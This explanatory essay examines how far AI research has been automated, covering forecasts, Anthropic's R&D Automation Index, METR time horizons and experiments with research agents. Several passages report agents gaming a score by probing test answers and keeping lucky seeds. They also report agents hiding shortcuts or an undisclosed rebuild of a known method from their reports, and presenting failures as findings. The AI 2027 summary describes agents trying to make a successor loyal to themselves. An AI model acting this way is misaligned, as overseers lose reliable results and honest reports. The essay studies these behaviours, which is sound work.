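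A month earlier, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its account of the three futures, had put the chance that a leading AI model could train its own successor without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. He bases this, among other reasons, on AI already being able to do much of the engineering, and on most progress coming from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks rather than from brilliant ideas. He gives 2027 lower odds because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. He expects a demonstration on a smaller model sooner, within a year or two.

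Clark says that if his forecast hasn't come true by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people must find a way around. This makes his forecast easier to check than Anthropic's three futures, although the 60% is his personal judgement from public evidence rather than the output of a model.

He forecasts what AI will be able to do, but not who will let it do so. For Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he described a system that someone could tell to "make a better version of yourself" and that would do so completely autonomously. That order would be a clear moment of decision. In *AI 2027* nobody gives such an order, because the agents are already doing most of the work by the time they could follow it.

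### Improvement without a single agent

By contrast, Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, thinks AI research speeds up through many specialised tools that each make some of the work easier, rather than through the traditional idea of one AI rewriting itself. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he notes that early researchers had to work out the calculus for training neural networks by hand. Software such as Theano automated it, which opened deep learning to many more people. Better methods for choosing a model's settings often cut the number of trial runs by a factor of ten or more. People use the improved tools to build better AI, some of which becomes part of the next tools.

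Drexler's account is a good corrective to the idea that research must pass to a single autonomous agent. He sees no need for one, because systems made of separate, steerable parts could be just as useful and less risky. Some people argue that the parts will almost inevitably merge into one powerful agent. He thinks current efforts to prevent this are probably adequate, but offers little support for that in the essay.

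Drexler expects AI to automate research tasks comprehensively and considers only the timing uncertain. He also points out that coordinating AI tools is itself a task. If AI takes over that task too, a set of separate tools could carry on the research without people. The research would then be autonomous in practice, even though no single agent was in charge.

He therefore disagrees with *AI 2027* mainly about what the automated laboratory would be like. OpenBrain's Agent-4 copies work as a collective with shared aims and try to make the next AI loyal to themselves. A collection of narrow tools might have no common aim, which could make the loss of human direction much less dangerous but would not prevent it.

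### What a scenario is evidence for

*AI 2027* describes a coherent path to autonomous research that doesn't require a reckless chief executive or a single dramatic decision. Its characters have ordinary motives, such as staying ahead of a rival, and each stage makes the next one easier.

A scenario can't show that the path it describes is likely. Suppose a scenario needs ten developments, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, even though every step seemed reasonable. Adding vivid details makes a scenario less probable, even as it makes it more convincing. But a company could reach autonomous research by many routes, so the outcome can be much more likely than any one scenario that leads to it.

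Comparing the early chapters with events gives some evidence of the scenario's accuracy. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. By August they had raised the figure to 70–90%. They were grading their own predictions, but these were specific enough for others to check.

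These grades mostly test the part of the story that extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. The authors consider their forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, but OpenBrain's staff lose most of their influence in 2027. The authors could not have used trends in test scores to predict what a company's leaders would do when their safety team asked them to switch off the AI that was their best researcher.

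## How much AI research has already been handed to AI?

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the AI research and development work inside Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February, but it did none of that work fully autonomously. These figures come from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index along with data on how Anthropic oversees agents and allocates computing power. Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

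The index adds up the delegated tasks, which nobody in the invented laboratory with the six approvals ever did.

### How Anthropic made the index

Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records, including work logs and Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. A Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), counts 378 categories at the finest level, which works out to an average of about 40 sampled tasks each.

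Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic took the scale from Epoch AI, which defines the six levels roughly as below. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Who does the work | Example: a training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | An engineer finds the fault alone |
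| AL1, marginal | AI is occasionally handy, but the same people do the work in the same way | The engineer asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs, and the engineer checks what it finds and works out the cause |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer lists possible causes, AI tests each one, and the engineer picks the fix |
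| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks AI to get the run working, then approves its fix |
| AL5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, fixes the fault and restarts the run |

In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and 26% was at AL4. That leaves at least 64% at AL3, where Claude did large chunks of the work while a person made the decisions.

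The evaluator METR reached a compatible conclusion after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between August and October. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR found that AI mostly helped researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of model training on its own. Researchers did tell METR about "signs of life".

### How far to trust the 26%

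The figure depends on how the judge distinguishes AL3 from AL4, and the difference is subtle. A person who steps in twice during a task might be directing it closely or only correcting its course. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale quite subjective.

Because so much of the work is at AL3, even a small share of mistakes there can noticeably change the estimate of how much work Claude leads. Suppose the judge rated one in ten pieces of AL3 work as AL4 and made no other mistakes. With 90% of the work at AL3 or above, the true share led by Claude would be about 19% instead of 26%. If the judge instead rated one in ten AL4 pieces too low, the true share would be about 29%.

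Another problem is that Claude both investigates the work and grades it, so two Claude models may misjudge Claude's contribution in the same way. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean PyTorch users, Park (2026) writes that an outside check would need a common method, and a third party or another company's model to test the judge. Anthropic said in September that it planned to embed independent evaluators to monitor measures like these.

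The source of the tasks may also affect the result. Written records capture code changes and requests for help well, but probably capture less of what a research lead decides on a walk or in a meeting. A sample of these records could therefore contain too little of the work that people still do.

The underlying change may have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests. If people had to correct Claude about five times on a typical task in February and three times in August, and the judge set the limit for AL4 at four, a large part of the work would newly count as AL4, although corrections fell by only 40%. The index could also stay flat for months while people supervised AL4 work less and less.

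Some of the work that Claude leads may be work that people never did. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for jobs that would otherwise not have been done, such as clearing up old problems. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Suppose people at a laboratory do 100 days' worth of work exactly as before, and AI leads another 35 days' worth that nobody would otherwise have done. AI then leads 35/135 of the work, or 26%, even though people have handed over none of their own. Anthropic's 26% can't all be of this kind, because Claude now writes code that engineers used to write. But the index measures how much of the current work AI leads, which is a little different from how much work people have handed over.

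### Why the count depends on how you divide the work

Epoch AI proposed its standard list of AI research tasks because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks AI can finish. Neither directly measures how much of a researcher's job AI can do. With a list, a forecaster could see which parts of the job a rising test score covers. Researchers could also survey staff about each task or sort a company's records of AI use into the same categories.

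The US job database, O\*NET, is too coarse for this. It describes about 1,000 jobs, and the one closest to AI researcher lists 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list breaks the work down two levels further. Its "run" phase, for example, contains three groups of tasks: watching training and test runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the models that serve the public stable.

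Any such list requires choices about where one task ends and the next begins, and these choices can change AI's share of the tasks a great deal even when the work itself stays the same. Suppose a list has four entries: designing experiments, writing code, watching runs and interpreting results. If AI leads the coding and the watching, it leads 50% of the tasks. Splitting the coding into five entries, such as loading the data and plotting the results, raises AI's share to six tasks out of eight, or 75%. Splitting experiment design into five entries instead lowers it to two out of eight, or 25%.

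Epoch AI splits a task if AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. This is sensible for tracking automation, because a half-automated task would otherwise get a single misleading grade. Epoch AI also divided tasks more finely where they involve research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste. If each entry counts equally, the extra entries lower the share that AI leads for as long as humans keep making such decisions.

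Anthropic's finest breakdown has 378 categories, about six times as many as Epoch AI's list has entries. Another company using a different list could therefore grade its work on the same scale and also report 26%, but have delegated much more or much less. Companies should share the list as well as the scale if their results are to be compared.

Even a shared list would go out of date. For example, Epoch AI suggests that agents may not need to write memos summarising key findings if they have other ways to communicate. That task would then drop off the list without AI having taken it over. AI might also make progress in ways that look nothing like present-day research, which a list of what human researchers do would miss.

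### A share of tasks is not a share of importance

Suppose a small research project consists of five tasks, two of which AI now leads:

| Task | Days it used to take | Who leads it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 1 | Person |
| Design the experiment | 2 | Person |
| Write the code | 10 | AI |
| Watch the training run | 5 | AI |
| Interpret the results | 2 | Person |

AI leads 40% of the tasks. Weighted by the time the tasks used to take, its share is 75% (15 of 20 days). But suppose also that a good researcher picks a worthwhile question one time in four, and a poor one does so one time in forty. Choosing badly then cuts the project's expected value by 90%, even though choosing is one task in five and took one day in twenty.

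The numbers are made up, but the pattern resembles what researchers describe. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) of Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers about their work. Owen concluded that forming hypotheses and planning are vital but take relatively little time, while coding and debugging are similarly important and take much longer.

The tasks people hand to AI can be important too. In the invented laboratory with the six approvals, a bug in the scoring code was enough to spoil the next model. When a project needs every step, failure at any of them can ruin the whole result, so it may be impossible to divide the project's importance among its steps in shares that add up to 100%.

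The 26% in Anthropic's index likewise depends on how much weight each category of work gets, and other measures give very different impressions of the same company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Measured by hours, AI did about 86% of the work. But that figure covers the whole company, including sales and contracts, and an hour of an agent's work is hardly equivalent to an hour of a person's.

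As agents' hours grew, a smaller share of Anthropic's new hires went into junior technical positions, and hiring managers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise. This is what one would expect if agents had mostly taken over tasks that senior staff used to give to junior staff. Wilmers and colleagues present the change as one that accompanied the growth in agents' work, and other causes could have contributed.

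Park reports that in one week of July, safety research used 6% of the computing power that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, but 12% of the part that went to AI-led work. The share of computing power going to AI-led work was therefore twice as high for safety research as for research overall. Perhaps Anthropic is delegating safety research sooner, as several plans for safe AI recommend, though one week is a short sample. These percentages are also a poor guide to effort because, as IT之家 notes, safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model.

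### How much of the code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code that never reach production.

Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because it includes only lines that the company can trace to Claude, and the tracing has gaps. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20%.

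Claude wrote most of the code in May, though it led less than 1% of the work in February and only 26% in August. These figures are compatible because an AI can write every line of a program at AL3, as long as a person decides what each part should do and puts the parts together. The share of code written by AI mainly measures how much of the typing it does. That share is also near its maximum, so it will be of little use for tracking further delegation. It could rise from 90% to 100% whether people were making all the decisions or none of them.

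Chan and colleagues advise using several measures of automation with different weaknesses rather than relying on any one. OpenAI's figures are useful here because they mostly cover other things. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how much its staff use agents, what the agents cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time and how many experiments they run.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

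The 46% is a success rate, so comparing it with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show which company has delegated more. What people delegate depends on the consequences of failure as well as how often it happens. A researcher might give agents every task of this length, even though they fail at more than half, if it is quick to see which attempts worked, or give them none if a wrong result that looks right would do too much harm.

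The figure helps to interpret OpenAI's announcement in September that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's definition includes some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, its agents were still failing to finish most tasks of a few hours on their own. That can be consistent with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed at most multi-day tasks. OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

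### What researchers expected in 2024

Owen interviewed eight researchers from industry, nonprofits and universities. They disagreed widely about how fast AI would automate their work, but all expected the automation over the following five years to come mainly from engineering tasks, such as coding and debugging. This implies that they expected AI to take over engineering before it took over coming up with ideas, although Owen did not ask them to rank the two.

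Two of the eight were very optimistic and predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected helpful assistants that could fully automate few tasks.

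Owen also showed the researchers two test problems. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism with a more efficient version, then retrain and test the model. The other was to find a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that an AI able to solve such problems on its own would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' hours, and six were sceptical that AI would have this ability soon.

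A little over two years later, the expected order looks broadly right, but most of the researchers look too cautious about the pace. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested settings one by one, found the one debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. One employee described the situation in 2026 as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them", which is close to what the two optimists expected by 2029. The upper bound of 50% also looks too low, at least for Anthropic, if AI is already making the whole company progress 1.7 times as fast.

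However, the division between AI doing the engineering and people supplying the ideas is less clear than the interviews suggested. OpenAI's agents fail at most of the engineering tasks that involve complex inference code. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project proposed their own hypotheses, though people had set the problem. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement when choosing goals.

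The researchers named five things that AI would have to get better at: reliability, open-ended planning, using long stretches of context, deep reasoning and novelty. On reliability, one of them described asking an agent to try out a method from a paper. If the agent reports failure, it may not be clear whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. This is still a practical problem when agents fail at half of their tasks, because a laboratory could unknowingly discard good ideas.

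AI has advanced further in open-ended planning. One researcher suggested it would be hard to automate a task in which an agent is told only that a model scores 75% on some test and that it must figure out how to raise the score to 80%. The weak-to-strong agents have since succeeded at much the same kind of task.

The same researcher thought AI would have difficulty inventing methods that work only at very large scale, since there are few earlier examples to learn from. AI's record is weaker on this kind of work, since the agents' label-correcting method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

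## Can AI systems carry a research project from start to finish?

An agent may be able to do every task in a research project and still fail at the project, because it has to get through all the tasks in a row. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one success doesn't affect the next, it gets through *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. For a project of ten steps, reliabilities of 90% and 99% give

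0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% and 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

so the less reliable agent usually fails at the project and the more reliable one usually succeeds. A test of separate tasks would make the two look almost equally good.

Real agents can do better than this because they notice some of their mistakes and try again. Let *c* be the chance that an agent notices a failed step, and *r* the chance that it then puts the step right. Its reliability at each step rises to

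*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *r*

If *p* and *r* are both 90%, an agent that detects every mistake completes each step 99% of the time and all ten steps 90% of the time. If it detects only half of its mistakes, it completes all ten steps 57% of the time.

Mistakes that come from a misunderstanding are harder to notice, because the agent relies on the same wrong assumption when it checks its work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even if it had done everything after the set-up perfectly, that conclusion would still have been wrong. A second agent checking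 the work wouldn't help if it made the same assumption.

Misunderstandings can also make an agent do worse than *pⁿ*. Tests of single tasks usually give the agent correct inputs, but in a project its inputs come from its own earlier steps, where it may have misunderstood something.

### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how well agents complete tasks with many steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it will complete half the time, based on over a hundred software tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, so a model with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

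In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. Anthropic reports an hour and a half for its model a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR then estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model in April 2026, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic estimates that it has doubled roughly every four months more recently.

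METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, which matter more when nobody can easily tell whether the agent has succeeded. Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80%, but the horizons are shorter. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about five hours. Some tasks are also harder than others of the same length, which would make the 80% horizon shorter still.

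The longest time horizons are the least certain, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Even a sixteen-hour horizon is only two working days, while a research paper can take months.

### Projects with a fixed score

Agents have done best at research where they can measure each attempt. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

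The size of these speed-ups depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as gains in real training. But they show a large improvement on the same test within a year. The test is a small research loop in which the model proposes a change, runs it, times it and then tries another. Errors are also easier to correct in this loop, because running the code immediately shows whether a change broke it or slowed it down.

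People working with AI on this sort of problem also benefit from better models. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, also from April 2026, was much closer to a whole research project. Nine agents closed 97% of the performance gap in five days, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, which Anthropic calculates as $22 per agent-hour.

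This comparison somewhat favors the agents. The researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also had less time. If they worked eight-hour days, they worked about 110 hours combined, a seventh of the agents' total.

The way the agents worked is better evidence that they can join steps together. In preliminary trials, Wen and colleagues gave the agents a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running full training and analysing the results. The agents did better without it. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, they first designed a quick experiment that used little compute to test the assumption, and ran full training only if it held. To plan this way, an agent has to think about several steps at once.

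The agents could also cheat on the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so some worked out the right answers to test questions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some tried many random seeds (arbitrary starting points for training) and kept the model that happened to score best. The researchers hadn't predicted these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. An automatic score can reveal an agent's honest mistakes, but not a method that raises the score without solving the problem.

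The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to an Anthropic summary quoted in Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter. Even the coding score was double that of the human-tuned methods. The other method worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

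The label-correcting method gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. It was not the best method, so this trial doesn't show how well the best one would transfer to a production-scale model.

In a later, more successful experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%.

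People had again chosen the problems, and public benchmarks already existed for all ten. The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same known technique. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a production model might need.

### Choosing the next step

Many research decisions don't come with a score. To test Claude's judgement on these, Anthropic reviewed sessions in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher followed an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged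 whether the tested model's next step or the researcher's was better.

The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

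Mythos Preview doesn't necessarily have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, which made their decisions easier to improve on. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic used this second set to check the judge for bias. A judge that simply liked AI-written suggestions would have preferred them in both sets. The 20% also makes it possible to estimate what would happen if a model made all the decisions. If a fraction *f* of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the model would have the better suggestion in

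0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

of cases. This is more than half only if *f* is above 68%, and Anthropic's researchers presumably don't go wrong two times in three. A researcher who asks Claude for advice when stuck could gain a lot from it, but one who always followed its advice would often swap a good plan for a worse one.

However, the 20% probably understates the models' judgement. When the researcher had made a strong move, a model that suggested the same move would not have counted as better. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had worked out, whereas nobody had tried the model's suggestion. In the set of detours, this hindsight favoured the models. A fairer test would also try the model's suggestion and would pick moments at random.

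### Harder and more open-ended projects

Even with a fixed score, agents can fail to find anything new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for improving a model after its initial training. Human researchers had recently published one such technique, SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen the paper. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips and no internet access.

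GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both repeated almost identical training runs until random variation produced a better result. By Fable 5's own description, the aim was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". GPT-5.6 Sol left these repeats out of its final report, and Fable 5 barely touched on them.

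The agents probably did so much worse here than in the weak-to-strong project partly because they started from a strong baseline, which left less room for easy improvements. Random variation could also be mistaken for progress. The weak-to-strong agents worked with small models that took less than two hours to train, and most of the older methods they had to beat scored only around 0.2.

Newer models still fell short of the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper, so lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results, although the method works. One of Owen's interviewees described this problem with failed experiments.

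Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most open-ended of these tests, which had no score, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. The human researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

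The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions very similar to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues similarly found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

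Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. In the formula, *c* was fairly high but *r* was low. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, though they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

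Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't specific to one model.

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. One was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such acceptances less weight because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also partly random. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again. This randomness is a reason to prefer reviewers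 who have spent months on the same question, as in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own day-to-day work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models in November and none met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the six on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

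The October round shows more clearly how far short AI systems fall. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

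The calculation for ten steps also applies to a task's requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. The average score could therefore rise a long way before Epoch AI could hand over many tasks, and the number it could hand over could then grow quickly.

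Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed chart-making from the test and now partly automates it. Removing tasks that AI can do makes the test harder, which may be part of the reason the leading models fail it. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so the tasks overlap only partly with the work of a company like Anthropic.

### Which steps join up

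The number of steps doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. METR's *Q* (2026), a note on how much AI has accelerated discovery, quotes an account of Anthropic's result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. A proof can be very long, but mathematicians agree on what counts as one, and software can often check each step. METR points out that even when a request is this generic, human expertise may have gone into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the solution.

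In AI research, agents are best at linking the steps of writing an experiment's code, running it, measuring the result and trying a variation. They can repeat this loop for days at low cost if they have a good metric to optimize. Moving from a small model to a full-size one is less dependable, since it worked for alignment failures with established benchmarks but not for the label-correcting method. OpenAI's "research intern", with its well-defined tasks, covers the more dependable part of the work.

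AI agents have trouble connecting the steps of a project when they have to decide what a result means for it. An agent may run an experiment that can't settle the question, mistake a fault in the set-up for a discovery, or drop a method that works. These failures fall between the ideas, which people often see as their own job, and the execution, which they think they can leave to AI. They occur in the lower layers of direction-setting, where a researcher decides whether to believe a result before planning the next experiment.

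These decisions take little time compared with coding and running experiments, so agents could do nearly all the hours of work in a project and still be unable to complete it alone. If a laboratory delegated these decisions to the models in these tests, its research might continue without people but produce much less of value. The laboratory might also be slow to notice, because both models in the SDPO test wrote reports that made a failed project look like a success. A manager who relied on such reports could easily conclude that the agents were ready for more responsibility.

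## How much do the remaining human tasks slow the whole?

Even if AI does nearly all the hours in a research project, the project still has to wait for whoever decides what the results mean. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up.

Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast. If the project used to take one year, that share now takes *a*/*s* of a year and the rest still takes 1 − *a*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

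speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

For a project that used to take 100 days, this works out as follows:

| What AI speeds up | Days for that part now | Days for the rest | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% of the work, made instant | 0 | 74 | 1.35 |
| 90% of the work, made 10 times as fast | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% of the work, made 100 times as fast | about 1 | 1 | 50 |

In the second case, people do a tenth of the original work, but that work now takes up more than half of the project's time. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut the project from 19 days to 10. In the third case, one day of human work takes up half the total time. If AI also did that day's work at the same hundredfold speed, the project would go twice as fast. Earlier in the process, as in the first case, handing over one more day of work would only cut the project from 74 days to 73, a speedup of about 1%.

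The first case uses Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads, 26%, but 1.35 is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual speed-up. People still supervise that 26%, so that work still takes time, and AI also speeds up much of the other 74%.

### When people move to the slow tasks

For a team, the formula assumes that anyone whose work AI takes over can help with what is left. Imagine a laboratory of 100 people, ten of whom choose and interpret experiments while the other 90 build and run them. AI then makes the building and running instant. If the 90 are just as good as the ten at choosing and interpreting, the laboratory can complete ten times as many experiments, as the formula predicts. If they are no good at it, the laboratory gets each result sooner but completes no more experiments than before, because the same ten people still have to choose and interpret them all.

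Most laboratories are presumably somewhere in between. Anthropic applies Amdahl's law to itself, citing its backlog of code review, which it uses an automated reviewer to reduce. It suggests that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

A laboratory can also change how it works to rely less on the slow step. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports one Anthropic researcher as saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Making experiments easier to run can partly make up for poor judgement. Someone whose ideas work one time in forty needs ten times as many attempts as someone whose ideas work one time in four, but that may be fine if each attempt takes almost no time or effort.

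Experiments still use computing power. If a laboratory's chips are already busy, running ten times as many experiments leaves each one with a tenth as many chips. Somebody also has to recognise the one good result among forty.

### Does *AI 2027* bet against the law?

Some critics of *AI 2027* say it underestimates how much the remaining slow work would hold back progress. Under Amdahl's law, the story's later progress multiplier of 25 would require that at most 80 hours of a 2,000-hour working year stay at the old speed. The limit would fall to eight hours for its multiplier of 250 and one hour for 2,000. Those hours include time spent waiting for experiments as well as time in meetings.

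The critics add that making a better model involves much more than the work of a typical machine-learning PhD. Somebody has to collect and clean data, hire people to check it, test the model for dangerous behaviour and keep thousands of chips running. If AI can't do one of these jobs, that job could delay the rest.

One reply is that the superhuman AI researcher in the story can, by definition, do the whole job, so no human tasks remain to slow it down. Such a system would probably have to learn new things about as efficiently as people do, so it could pick up most missing skills. It wouldn't need to be a great novelist to improve a model's fiction, since the people who do this now aren't great novelists either. Some jobs, such as buying chips and designing products for customers, matter less to how fast a company can improve its models internally.

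This answers the objection that the authors forgot about bottlenecks, but it makes the forecast depend on AI becoming good at everything that matters within a few months. It also doesn't remove the wait for computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for that wait, which is one reason their multipliers are much lower than the speed at which the AIs in their forecast think.

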